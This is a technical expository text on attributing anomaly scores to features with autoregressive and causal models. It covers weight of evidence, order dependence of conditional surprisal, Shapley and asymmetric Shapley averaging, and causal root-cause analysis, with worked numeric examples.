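By Bayes' rule, the weights add up to the change in the log odds of A over B. Suppose the odds are even before the engineer sees the record, so the log odds are zero. The temperature reading has probability 0.4 in class A and 0.1 in class B, so the ratio is 4 and the weight is 1.39. Given that temperature, the vibration reading has probability 0.3 in A and 0.6 in B, so the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −0.69. The sum is 0.69, which gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of repair.

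Both readings are evidence, even though neither is surprising in either class. The job number has the same probability in both classes, so its weight is zero. The weights don't include the starting odds. If only one machine in 100 needs repair, the same readings raise the odds that a machine needs repair from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance.

A *generative classifier* learns how probable records are in each class and then applies Bayes' rule. One way to build it is to train an autoregressive model for each class. The weights of evidence are then intrinsic attributions, because the classifier computes the probabilities to make its decision. Zhang and colleagues effectively built such a classifier for spam. When they had examples of spam, they fine-tuned the reference model on them and got results competitive with the best spam detectors. In this system, each token's log ratio is its weight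 of evidence for or against spam.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposed using these weights to explain a classifier's predictions, partly because they separate the evidence from the starting odds. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues developed the idea further in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021). They argue that people tend to explain why one thing happened instead of another, and to do so in several simple steps, so their method rules out the alternatives in stages. For a diagnosis of flu, it might first show the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, and then for flu over other viral diseases. It can also group related features, although the individual weights depend on the order of the features or groups.

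Most classifiers do not compute the probability of their inputs. For these, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a separate probability model to the classifier's predictions and take the weights from that model. This surrogate explanation is only as good as the fitted model. When they tested how accurately this method recovers the true weights, both models assumed that features are independent within each class, so the test did not measure the error that arises when that assumption is wrong.

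Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also tested the explanations on ten machine-learning practitioners. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants answered questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with the categories' starting probabilities during the tutorial. Seven participants accurately answered why the model had rejected certain categories, which required the step-by-step explanations. Two got answers wrong because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value.

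These results suggest that experienced users can work with weights of evidence after some training. The study did not compare weights of evidence with other kinds of explanation, such as SHAP, so it does not show that they are easier to use. The news model was also a random forest, which does not compute input probabilities, so the participants saw surrogate explanations.

### Choosing a reference

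Suppose a fault appears in 2% of records from machines that need repair and in 0.1% of records from machines in good order. Its weight of evidence for repair is then ln 20, or 3.0. The table compares this with the other scores for the same fault. For every score, a higher number means stronger evidence of a problem.

| Score | Question | Job number | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw surprisal | How improbable was this value? | 13.8 | 6.9 |
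| Surprisal minus expected surprisal | How much more surprising was it than usual for this column? | 0 | 6.9 |
| Surprisal minus surprisal under the background model | How much less probable is it in normal records than in scrambled ones? | 0 | 4.6 |
| Weight of evidence | How strongly does it favour repair over good order? | 0 | 3.0 |

An analyst who has only normal records and no idea what an anomaly might look like can use the expected surprisal. A background model requires a guess about what anomalies and normal records have in common, and weight of evidence requires enough examples of both classes to model each one. The methods can also rank values differently. If faults were equally common in both kinds of machine, a fault would still score 6.9 nats after the entropy correction, but its weight of evidence would be zero.

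## How the order of features changes the attribution

Subtracting a reference makes the scores of different columns easier to compare, but each score still depends on which features came earlier in the ordering. Even with only two features, changing the order can completely reverse the attribution.

### July and snow

Suppose a weather log covers only January and July and records each day as either snowy or hot. Half the days fall in each month, and half are snowy, but nearly all the snowy days are in January.

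| | Snow | Heat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| January | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A record of snow in July has probability 0.01 and a surprisal of 4.61 nats. If the model takes the month first, July has probability 0.5 and scores 0.69. Given July, snow has probability 0.01 ÷ 0.50, or 0.02, and scores 3.91. If the model takes the weather first, snow scores 0.69 and July scores 3.91. (Rounding puts some of the sums here off by 0.01.)

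| Ordering | Score for July | Score for snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month, then weather | 0.69 | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Weather, then month | 3.91 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

An analyst would check the weather reading if given the first set of scores, but the date if given the second. Both attributions are complete and come from the same perfect model.

Both readings fit the probabilities equally well. Changing July to January would give a record with probability 0.49, and so would changing snow to heat, so either correction would lower the surprisal to 0.71 nats. Only the combination of July and snow is unusual, and the chain rule attributes that to whichever value comes second.

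Subtracting the expected surprisal doesn't remove the effect of order. With the month first, the expected surprisal is 0.69 nats for the month and 0.10 for the weather, so the corrected scores are 0 for July and 3.81 for snow. With the weather first, the two scores swap.

The petrol station payment has the same problem. If we leave out the country and the time, the petrol station scores 2.30 and the amount 7.60 when the merchant comes first, as before. If 1% of all payments are between €900 and €1,000, then with the amount first, the amount scores 4.61 and the petrol station 5.30, so the merchant now looks more unusual than the amount.

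In longer records, a feature's score depends on which features come before it, but not on the order of those earlier features. Each feature in a record of four therefore has up to 8 possible scores, one for each set of features that could precede it. In a record of 30 features, each can have more than 500 million. Swapping two neighbouring features changes only their scores, and the sum of those two scores stays the same.

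### Duplicate features

Order matters most when two columns carry the same information. In the earlier example of a country and a currency that determine each other, the country got all 4.61 nats because it came first. With the currency first, the two scores swap. If five columns repeat the same rare value, the first gets the whole score and the other four get zero.

A score of zero therefore means that the earlier values made this one certain, even if it is rare. Deleting the first of the five columns and retraining the model would move the 4.61 nats to the next copy.

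Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but partial copies are common, such as a date of birth and an age, a price before and after tax, or two neighbouring pixels. In *LogitBoost autoregressive networks*, Goessling (2017) measured how much the earlier pixels helped a model predict the central pixel in small images of letters. The four nearest of these, to the left and just above, together explained about 62% of the uncertainty. If the central pixel came before those four, the model would have to predict it without that information, and the pixel's score would usually be higher.

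Features that partly duplicate each other can also conflict. If a form gives a date of birth in 1950 and an age of seven, whichever column comes second gets the high score, just as in the weather log.

### Conditioning on every other feature

Detectors that score each feature given all the others do not depend on the order of the features. July has probability 0.02 given snow, and snow has probability 0.02 given July, so both score 3.91 nats. This treats the two features equally, but it counts the mismatch twice, so the attribution is no longer complete: the scores add up to 7.82 nats, while the record's surprisal is 4.61.

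For two features, the difference between the sum of these scores and the record's surprisal is

[−ln p(x₁ | x₂) − ln p(x₂ | x₁)] − [−ln p(x₁, x₂)] = −ln [ p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) p(x₂)) ]

Without the minus sign, the right-hand side is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two values. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they were independent, July and snow would occur together with probability 0.25 instead of 0.01, so the pointwise mutual information is ln 0.04, or −3.22 nats. The sum is therefore 3.22 nats too high.

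The same 3.22 nats is the difference between a feature's two possible scores, 3.91 and 0.69, and it moves from one feature to the other when the order changes. If two features are independent, their pointwise mutual information is zero, so the order makes no difference and the scores add up correctly either way.

When two values fit together, the sum of their scores is too low instead. July and heat together have a surprisal of 0.71 nats, but each value has probability 0.98 given the other, so the two scores add up to only 0.04. For exact duplicates, such as the country and the currency, both scores are zero.

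In a longer record, swapping two neighbouring features shifts their pointwise mutual information, given everything before them, from one feature's score to the other's. The scores are therefore most sensitive to order where features depend strongly on each other. Those dependencies are also the main reason to use a joint model for anomaly detection, since separate models of each feature would be enough if the features were independent.

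Scaling the two scores of 3.91 down to 2.30 each restores completeness, because they then add up to 4.61. Averaging the two orderings, as Shapley values do, gives the same scores here. But rescaling fails for duplicates, because both scores are zero and no multiplier can make them add up to 4.61.

### When the total changes too

In all the examples so far, the order changes how the total is divided but not the total. This is a mathematical effect and would remain in a perfect model. A second effect, which comes from imperfect learning, also changes the total. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) also separates these effects: with exact conditional probabilities, predicting from left to right and from right to left gives the same distribution, but the two distributions can differ when the model makes errors.

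A model trained in a single order defines one joint distribution, even if it fits the data badly. If the model takes the month first, one could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of July given snow, and the new scores would still add up to the old total. The total can change only if someone trains another model in a different order or uses one network to estimate conditional probabilities in several orders.

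Suppose such a network gives July and snow a probability of 0.5 each when they come first. It gives snow a probability of 0.02 after July, but July a probability of 0.05 after snow. The record's surprisal is 4.61 nats with July first and 3.69 nats with snow first. No joint distribution is consistent with all four probabilities, because the probability of July with snow would have to be both 0.01 and 0.025. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) says that each order then has its own "pseudo-joint" distribution, so the choice of order becomes part of the model.

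Papamakarios gives an example in which a model can learn the data in only one order. The feature x₂ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4. Given x₂, the feature x₁ follows a bell curve with mean x₂²/4 and variance 1. A model that predicts each feature with a single bell curve can represent this distribution exactly if it takes x₂ first.

The reverse order doesn't work. If x₁ is 4, then x₂ is probably close to either 3.7 or −3.7. A single bell curve has only one peak, and the best fit puts it at 0, so the model gives the highest density to a value that almost never occurs.

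The order of the features has a large effect on the attribution. The table gives the scores for the anomalous record x₁ = 4, x₂ = 0 when each bell curve has the best possible mean and variance.

| Ordering | Score for x₁ = 4 | Score for x₂ = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, then x₁ | 8.92 | 1.61 | 10.53 |
| x₁, then x₂ | 2.97 | 2.21 | 5.18 |

The average record has a surprisal of about 3.5 nats under the true distribution. The model with the right order gives this record a far higher total surprisal and attributes most of it to x₁. The other model misses most of the anomaly, so it attributes little to either feature.

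A more flexible model can fix this. Papamakarios stacked five of these networks, each modelling what the previous one left unexplained, and the stack learned the two-peaked shape without a change in the order of the features.

### Models that do equally well in any order

Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, found no evidence that the order of the variables affected the quality of their models, which predicted the movements of Acrobot, a simulated robot arm with two joints. Their autoregressive model predicted each variable with a mixture of bell curves, which can have several peaks, and they suggest that this flexibility is why order did not matter. They tested only Acrobot and leave open the possibility that their findings apply only to it.

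Even if the result holds generally, it doesn't solve the problem with the attributions. Likelihood, one of the main measures of quality, depends on the total. Models with different orders will agree on the total if they all fit the data well, but better learning won't make them agree on how to divide it among the features. The July and snow scores came from a perfect model and still reversed when the order changed.

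One version of Acrobot, for example, records an angle as its sine and its cosine. Once the sine is known, only two values of the cosine are possible, and the arm's recent movements often determine which is correct. Whichever feature comes second is therefore easy to predict, and if a faulty sensor makes the two inconsistent, the attribution method assigns the error to the second.

Goessling reports similar totals for images and some evidence of how they build up. Goessling's model uses a separate set of decision trees to predict each of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white handwritten digit. It was trained on the pixels in their stored order and in two orders based on each pixel's uncertainty. One runs inwards from the predictable background at the border, and the other runs outwards from the centre.

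The average log-likelihood of the test images was −86.49 for the stored order, −86.53 from the border inwards and −86.15 from the centre outwards. These differ by less than half a percent, but the running totals look very different. When the model starts at the border, the last pixels contribute most of the total, and when it starts at the centre, the first pixels do. The first 78 pixels from the centre were enough for the model to fill in the rest of a digit well, so the later pixels added little to the total.

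This is weaker evidence of reversed attribution than it first appears. The late pixels in one order and the early pixels in the other are both near the centre, so the same region probably accounts for most of the total in both cases. Changing the order is more likely to shift scores between neighbouring pixels within that region. The log-likelihoods are also averages over many images, so the totals for a single image could differ by more.

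Designers of anomaly detectors mostly treat feature order as a problem for the total anomaly score. Rozner and colleagues trained three models on random column orders and combined their log-likelihoods to make the score more reliable. In *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018) tested a PixelCNN detector that failed on nine of the ten digits. They named its fixed pixel order as a possible cause, but did not test the effect of order separately from the difficulty of modelling raw pixels.

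Abati and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear method for finding the right order for a given set of variables. Their detector compresses each image into a short code and trains the compression and the autoregressive model together, so the code adapts to a fixed order. This avoids choosing an order for the pixels, but the conditional scores then belong to the elements of the code, and an analyst would need another method to trace them back to the image.

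### Language models trained in different orders

The same questions arise for text. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the example of a dataset containing the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written with a two-digit answer, such as 3 × 4 = 12. A perfect forward model gives each factor a probability of one in nine and is then certain of the answer. A perfect backward model starts with the last digit of the answer.

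| Model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Backward | 0 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.91 | 4.39 |

Of the 81 expressions, 12 end in 2, which gives the final digit a score of 1.91. Four of those 12 have the answer 12, and only one of the four has 4 as its second factor, so the first factor is then certain. The total score is the same under both models, but every digit's score is different. The forward model attributes all the surprisal to the question, while the backward model attributes most of it to the answer.

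In real language models, even the total surprisal depends slightly on the order of prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design and data, one predicting the next token and the other the previous one. In English, the average surprisal was 2.88 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, which is 0.76% higher. In French, it was 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards, which is 2.65% higher. The forward model had lower surprisal in all eight languages they tried, and its advantage grew with the length of the context.

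*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier comparisons because the forward and backward models often weren't scoring the same sequence. Some comparisons left out the marker that starts a text, so the forward model never scored the first token and the backward model never scored the last. Others retrained the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, on reversed text. Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained theirs in one check, but it made little difference, and their main experiments included the starting marker in both directions.

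Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers, all with the same tokenizer and starting marker. They used three model sizes and three token orders: forward, backward and a fixed scramble. They compared the models' perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) on 9,413 sequences. The forward and backward perplexities had a correlation of 0.995, although the forward models were consistently slightly better and the gap widened with model size. The scrambled models did much worse, and their perplexities had a correlation of between 0.89 and 0.96 with those of the forward models.

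The chain rule holds for the scrambled order as well as the forward and backward orders, so the scrambled order's much higher surprisal must come from learning. Luo and colleagues link this higher surprisal to attention, because the forward and backward models attended strongly to nearby tokens and scrambling separates words that belong together.

The correlation of 0.995 is good evidence that the forward and backward totals nearly agree. It doesn't mean that the same tokens have high scores in both directions, because perplexity averages over the whole sequence. In the multiplication example the perplexities would match exactly.

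### One language model that works in any order

Forward and backward models are separate networks, so some of their disagreement could come from differences in training. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) avoids this by testing a single model, LLaDA-2.1-mini, a diffusion language model that starts with hidden tokens and can reveal them in different orders. Yao scored the same 1,000 web texts several times, changing only the order. Each text had a 32-token opening and a 128-token continuation, and the score was the probability of the continuation.

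The average surprisal was 3.00 nats per token from left to right and 3.49 when each step revealed the correct token to which the model gave the lowest probability. The difference is about 63 nats over 128 tokens. The second order is an extreme case, and finding it requires knowing the correct text in advance. But a model whose conditional probabilities all came from one joint distribution would give the same total even in that order, so this model's conditional probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

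The order could vary only within blocks of 32 tokens, because the model always processes the blocks from left to right. The test therefore does not measure how much the total would change if a model could reveal the whole text in any order.

Yao also found two orders that gave nearly the same total log-probability but divided it differently among the tokens. One order was left to right, and the other revealed the correct tokens with the highest probability first. The variance of the individual log-probabilities differed by about a factor of two. Even when a trained language model assigns a text almost the same probability under different orders, the order can determine whether the surprisal is spread out or concentrated on a few tokens.

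The same issue arises for tables in AnoLLM, where one network scores each row in 21 column orders. A simple check would be to compare a row's 21 total scores, leaving out the column names. Any difference between them means the model's conditional probabilities are inconsistent. If the totals agree but a column's score still varies a lot between orders, the variation comes mainly from that column's dependence on the others, and more training would not remove it.

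With a language model, reordering the features can also change the text. Even a perfect model of English may give different probabilities to "The month is July and the weather is snow" and "The weather is snow and the month is July". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect. It used trained probes to estimate the models' probabilities for pairs of statements joined by "and", and reversing a pair changed the conditional probabilities calculated from those estimates. The size of the change varied substantially between models and subjects. The paper attributes the order effect to the measurement method and cautions against concluding that the models' underlying beliefs depend on order.

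### Is the order of text special?

People write and read text in one direction, which might seem to settle which conditional scores to use.

There is good evidence that the usual direction is easier to learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some processes are easier to compute forwards than backwards. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from their product, so a text that gives the factors before the product is easier to predict forwards. An ideal predictor with unlimited computation would do equally well in both directions.

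*Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026) argues that training a model on every possible order wastes capacity on orders that suit language badly. Yao found that when LLaDA-2.1-mini revealed the tokens it was most confident about first, the actual words appeared in an order close to left to right. This supports the argument only tentatively, because the model's design already fixes the order of the blocks.

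But the advantage is small for ordinary reversal. Papadopoulos and colleagues recall a 1951 test by Claude Shannon, in which predicting the previous letter felt much harder to people than predicting the next one, but their scores were only slightly worse. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) explains how language can have a clear direction even though its total surprisal is the same both ways. Reversed English looks nothing like English, but a model trained on it could in theory reach the same average surprisal. The standard training loss therefore does not reward a model for capturing the direction of language.

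An order that is easier to learn gives a more accurate total, but that doesn't mean it divides the total more correctly. "It was July, and snow was falling" and "Snow was falling, and it was July" describe the same day. A left-to-right model will tend to give a high score to "snow" in the first sentence and to "July" in the second, so which word looks anomalous depends on which fact the writer mentions first.

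The order of features is more meaningful when the data are chronological. For hospital records like those Burkhart and colleagues studied, scores based only on earlier events are useful for alerting a doctor as events happen, because later events are not yet available.

These scores are less useful for finding mistakes afterwards. Suppose a nurse enters the wrong diagnosis when a patient arrives. Because the diagnosis is a common one, it gets a low score. The treatments that follow are correct for the patient's real condition but don't fit the recorded diagnosis, so they get high scores. Someone checking the highest scores would start with the correct entries and have to work back to the wrong one.

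## Averaging over orders or choosing a causal one

When the order of the features determines which one gets the high score, an analyst can average each feature's score over every possible order, so that no order is favored. The analyst can instead choose one order for a good reason, and the usual candidate is causal order, which puts causes before their effects.

### Why the average is a Shapley value

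Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what a group S of members would earn on their own. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) defines a member's Shapley value as how much v rises when that member joins, averaged over all orders in which the team could assemble.

For a record, the members are the features, and v(S) can be the surprisal of the values in S on their own:

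v(S) = −ln p(x_S)

The empty group has v = 0. When feature i joins the features in S, v rises by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = −ln p(x_S, xᵢ) + ln p(x_S) = −ln p(xᵢ | x_S)

This is the conditional score of feature i when the features in S come before it. A feature's mean conditional score over all orders is therefore its Shapley value in this game. In every order, the scores add up to the record's surprisal, so the averages do too.

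July and snow therefore get 2.30 nats each, as in the previous section. Each average is the value's own surprisal, 0.69 nats, plus 1.61 nats. The 1.61 is half of the 3.22 nats of extra surprisal that arise because July and snow rarely occur together.

The average always splits the mismatch equally between two features, so it can't show which of them caused it, and their ranking depends only on how rare each value is by itself. In the petrol station payment, the station averages 3.80 nats and the amount 6.10. The amount ranks first because only 1% of payments are that large, while 10% are at petrol stations.

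A third feature can break the tie. Suppose the weather log also records whether the temperature was below freezing, which it always is on snowy days and never is on hot ones. For a record of July, snow and below freezing, July's average score is 2.84 nats and the other two features average 0.88 each. This is sensible if a separate instrument measured the temperature, because two independent readings then contradict the date. But if software filled in the temperature from the weather entry, a single wrong weather entry would produce the same scores, and the correct date would get the highest one.

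Averaging over orders also splits the score among duplicate columns. A country and a currency that determine each other get 2.30 nats each instead of 4.61 and zero, and five copies of the same value would get 0.92 each. An unrelated column with a score of 1.5 would then rank above all five, even though the repeated value is much rarer. Treating the five columns as a single feature avoids this, but someone has to know that they belong together.

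Averaging over orders doesn't help with columns that are always hard to predict. A random job number scores 13.8 nats in every order, so its average is also 13.8. The corrections for this still work because Shapley values are linear. For example, averaging the log ratio between a model and a background model gives the difference between their Shapley values.

This game also differs from the one most explanation software uses. Frye and colleagues describe the standard approach as keeping the features in S and filling in the others at random from the data. With census data, this can put "never married" and "husband" in the same record. This can't happen in the game based on surprisal, which leaves the missing features out of the probability.

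### The cost of averaging

Ten features have about 3.6 million orders, and 30 features have about 2.7 × 10³². Many orders share the same conditional probabilities, but averaging over every order of 30 features still requires computing about 16 billion distinct probabilities. In practice one has to use a random sample of orders.

AnoLLM already does this, since a column's average score over the 21 random orders estimates its Shapley value, apart from the adjustment for text length. The estimate is fairly rough. If a column scores 0.69 in half of all orders and 3.91 in the other half, the average of 21 random orders has a standard error of about 0.35 nats. AnoLLM reuses the same 21 orders for every row, so a column that happens to come early too often does so in every row. Pairing each random order with its reverse would help, because every column would then come before every other column in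 exactly half the orders.

### Models that can use any order

Averaging requires a model that can predict a feature from any set of other features. *A Deep and Tractable Density Estimator* (Uria, Murray and Larochelle, 2014) describes a way to train one. Each training step picks a random order and a random point in it, hides the features after that point, and trains the network to predict them from the visible ones. The network also receives a list of which features are visible, which distinguishes a hidden feature from one whose value is zero.

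*Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom et al., 2022) connected this training method to diffusion models. Masked diffusion language models, such as the one Yao tested, are trained similarly. These networks usually need a separate pass for each step of an order because the visible set changes each time. AnoLLM scores a whole order in one pass because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

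The derivation above also assumes that v(S) has a single value for each group of features, which is true only if the model's conditional probabilities are consistent with each other. The network in the previous section's example gave snow a probability of 0.02 after July, but July a probability of 0.05 after snow. Its averages are 1.84 nats for July and 2.30 for snow, which add up to 4.15, the mean of the two conflicting totals. The true probabilities treat July and snow identically, so the 0.46-nat gap between their averages is entirely a learning error, although it looks like a finding about the record.

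Shih, Sadigh and Ermon worked on a related problem in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, also from 2022. They point out that an any-order network learns the same joint distribution in many redundant ways, so they train it on a smaller set of conditional probabilities. For the weather log, the network could learn the probabilities of the month, the weather, and the weather given the month. The probability of the month given the weather can then be calculated with Bayes' rule. This leaves only one way to calculate v for each group, so the Shapley values add up exactly. They may still be inaccurate if the network has learned the probabilities badly.

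Another option is to average over separately trained networks. Rozner and colleagues do this with three random orders to improve the total score, weighting each network by how strongly its log-likelihood correlates with those of the others. These weights may make sense for detection, but they don't justify preferring one network's division of the score among the columns. With only three orders, the averages would also be much rougher than AnoLLM's.

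### Giving some orders more weight

Frye and colleagues argue that equal treatment is often the wrong goal. If one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want all the credit to go to the cause and none to its effect. Their *asymmetric Shapley values* allow this by giving each order π a weight w(π), with the weights adding up to one. In the surprisal game, the value for feature i is

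φᵢ = Σ w(π) × (conditional score of feature i in order π)

where the sum runs over all orders. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Putting all the weight on one order gives the conditional scores of an ordinary autoregressive model. Both remedies are therefore choices of weights, and there are many options in between. An analyst who knows only that age comes before education can give equal weight to all orders that respect that and zero to the rest.

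Frye and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers, where the target score is a predicted probability rather than a surprisal. One network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. For the asymmetric values, age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features. Both values are averages over many people. The asymmetric one measures how much sex contributes to the prediction before any features further down the causal chain are included.

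A second experiment used almost the opposite order. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions. In both, women applied more often to one of the two departments, and in one set men benefited from referrals that the data did not record. To test for unfair treatment, they put department before gender, so that gender would get credit only for what the choice of department could not explain. Gender's value was close to zero in the set without referrals and clearly above zero in the set with them. The right order therefore depends on the question as well as the causal graph.

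A third experiment used brain recordings with 178 time steps. When the steps had to come in chronological order, the asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because later steps added little new information. Ordinary Shapley values spread the importance over the whole recording. Frye and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each initial stretch of the recording, and the accuracies closely matched the running totals of the asymmetric values. This is good evidence that the asymmetric values measure what each step adds to the earlier ones. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the result doesn't show that the first 25 steps matter more to the brain.

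*shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package for this, in which the user supplies a partial causal order and can leave features in the same group unordered. The package also offers a related method, causal Shapley values, for which the user must specify whether hidden common causes affect each group. Frye and colleagues warn that an expert should check any causal information before it is used, because wrong information would cancel out the benefits.

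### Scoring each feature given its causes

A causal order has a useful property for conditional scores. If the causal graph is complete, with no loops and no hidden common causes, each feature depends on the earlier features only through its direct causes. Its score is then

sᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

A graph may allow several causal orders, but a perfect model gives each feature the same score in all of them. The score measures how unusual the feature's value was given what normally produces it.

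Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, argue that this is the right way to look for the source of an anomaly, and that it is irrelevant whether a value is likely given its effects. Their numerical example could describe a river. The downstream flow is the upstream flow plus some local inflow, and the upstream flow and local inflow vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. One day the upstream flow is 2 above its mean and the local inflow is 1 above, so the downstream flow is 3 above.

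The downstream flow is about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, slightly more extreme than the upstream flow. But given the upstream flow, it is only one standard deviation higher than expected. Ranking the two stations by how extreme each reading is would put the wrong one first.

Janzing and colleagues tested this on 190 simulated graphs with 18 variables each, where every variable had a 15% chance of being deliberately disturbed. Scores that accounted for the causes identified the disturbed variables consistently better than scores based on each variable alone.

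Janzing and colleagues also used daily readings from three English rivers, the Hodder, the Ribble and the Calder, and from a station just below the point where they meet. On 16 March 2019 the flow at that station was the highest in the test period. It was 9.58 standard deviations from normal on its own, but only 2.39 given the flows upstream. Three days earlier, all four stations had high scores even after accounting for the flows upstream. They suggest heavy rain was the cause. Rain affects every station but was not in their graph, so the scores could not identify it. The true source of the unusual readings is unknown, so the river data illustrate the method but cannot test whether it finds the right source.

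Their scores are not surprisals. They use the probability of a value at least as unusual as the one observed:

score = −ln P(a value as improbable as this one, or more so)

This deals with two problems from the factory log. All job numbers are equally improbable, so each scores zero. A voucher number scores only 0.69 nats, because half of all records have one, while a fault still scores 6.9. However, these scores no longer add up directly to a total. Two independent scores of 3 nats combine to about 4.1 instead of 6, because a record with more features has more chances to contain something unusual.

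### Tracing one extreme value to its source

The scores so far divide up the improbability of a whole record, but an engineer often wants to know why one variable was extreme, such as the time taken to confirm an order. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this that combines a causal graph with Shapley averaging.

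The method requires a formula for each variable in terms of its causes and an independent noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. In the river example, the noise terms are the upstream flow itself and the local inflow, which together determine the downstream flow exactly.

The earlier version by Janzing and colleagues shows how the averaging works. The chance of a downstream flow of 3 or more is 1.7%, which gives a score of 4.08 nats. Fixing the upstream flow at 2 raises the chance to 16% and lowers the score to 1.84. Fixing the local inflow at 1 as well makes the result certain, so the score falls to zero. When the upstream flow is fixed first, it therefore accounts for 2.24 nats and the inflow for 1.84. When the inflow is fixed first, it accounts for 0.29 and the upstream flow for 3.78. Averaging the two orders gives 3.01 for the upstream flow and 1.07 for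 the inflow.

Averaging is easier to defend here than it was for July and snow, because the noise terms are independent and the causal graph has already separated each variable's own contribution from what it inherited. But the method relies heavily on the graph and the formulas. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the method assumes the fault is not a change in the connections between variables, such as a pipe suddenly letting through twice as much water. The paper's own method treats such changes as possible causes too.

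*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the averaging with gradients. Its method, SIREN, trains networks to estimate the scores of the noise terms, where "score" means the gradient of a log-probability, not an attribution. It then moves the noise terms step by step from their values in the anomalous record towards normal ones, and adds up how much each term changes the surprisal of the target variable along the way.

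Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods on simulated faults, where the true causes were known. They scored each method's ranking with a measure that reaches 100 when the true causes are at the top. The table shows the average scores for 100 random graphs and for a simulated online shop with delays in its cloud services.

| Method | Random graphs | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| How extreme each variable is on its own | 41.6 | 43.8 |
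| How far each variable is from the value its causes predict | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| Shapley values of the noise terms | 58.6 | 92.2 |
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 |

The method in the second row is the closest to a conditional score in causal order, and it did far better than ignoring the causes. This is direct evidence about attribution, unlike the detection results for tables. But every method except the one in the first row received the correct causal graph, so an analyst with a doubtful graph would probably get worse results.

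SIREN's advantage over Shapley values disappeared in the cloud services simulation, where the relationships are linear. The random graphs used neural networks for the relationships, so SIREN may help mainly when the relationships are complicated. In a third simulation, of deliveries in a supply chain, SIREN scored 92.7 for its top-ranked cause and the Shapley method scored 77.0.

Nguyen and colleagues also claim that SIREN's attributions are complete, but their proof has a gap. The formula multiplies each variable's sum by half the distance between its anomalous and normal values. The proof omits this factor as a constant, although it differs between variables. The attributions therefore need not add up to the change in surprisal. This matters less for ranking causes than for measuring how much each contributed.

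### When a causal order points to the wrong feature

The month affects the weather but not the reverse, so a causal order for the weather log puts the month first. This order attributes 0.69 nats to July and 3.91 to snow. That attribution is right if it really snowed in July or the weather sensor failed, but wrong if someone mistyped the date.

Even perfect probabilities are not enough to identify which part of a record is unusual. For example, one weather station might always record the right date but have out-of-season weather on 2% of days. At another, the weather might always be in season, but the clerk enters the wrong month 2% of the time. If a record shows snow in July, the unusual part is the weather at the first station and the date at the second. Yet both stations produce the same table of probabilities, with July and snow together on 1% of days.

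The causal graph for the second station also has to include the clerk. The real month, which the log does not contain, causes both the weather and the date that the clerk writes down. Since the weather indicates the real month, taking the weather first gives the useful scores, with 3.91 nats for July. A causal order for the data therefore has to reflect how each entry got into the record, as well as how the world works. Many tables contain both unusual events and typing mistakes, and no single order suits both.

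When a better order doesn't help, more data can. For example, if the entries before and after this one are from January, its date is probably wrong, and a model that includes those entries will give the date a high score.

Janzing and colleagues describe a high conditional score as evidence against the assumption that the usual causal structure still holds for the record. In the example of July and snow, such a score doesn't show which of the two entries is wrong.

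### Working without a known graph

Most tables don't come with a causal graph, but a result proved by Janzing and colleagues offers some help. With their tail-probability scores, a variable that scores at least c has at most a 5% chance of being linked to one that scores at least c + 3 nats. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) study the case where an engineer has only one anomalous record. They prove that weak anomalies are unlikely to cause stronger ones in polytrees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two variables.

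An engineer could therefore start with the most extreme variables and look at weaker ones later. This would not work for July and snow, because each is ordinary on its own.

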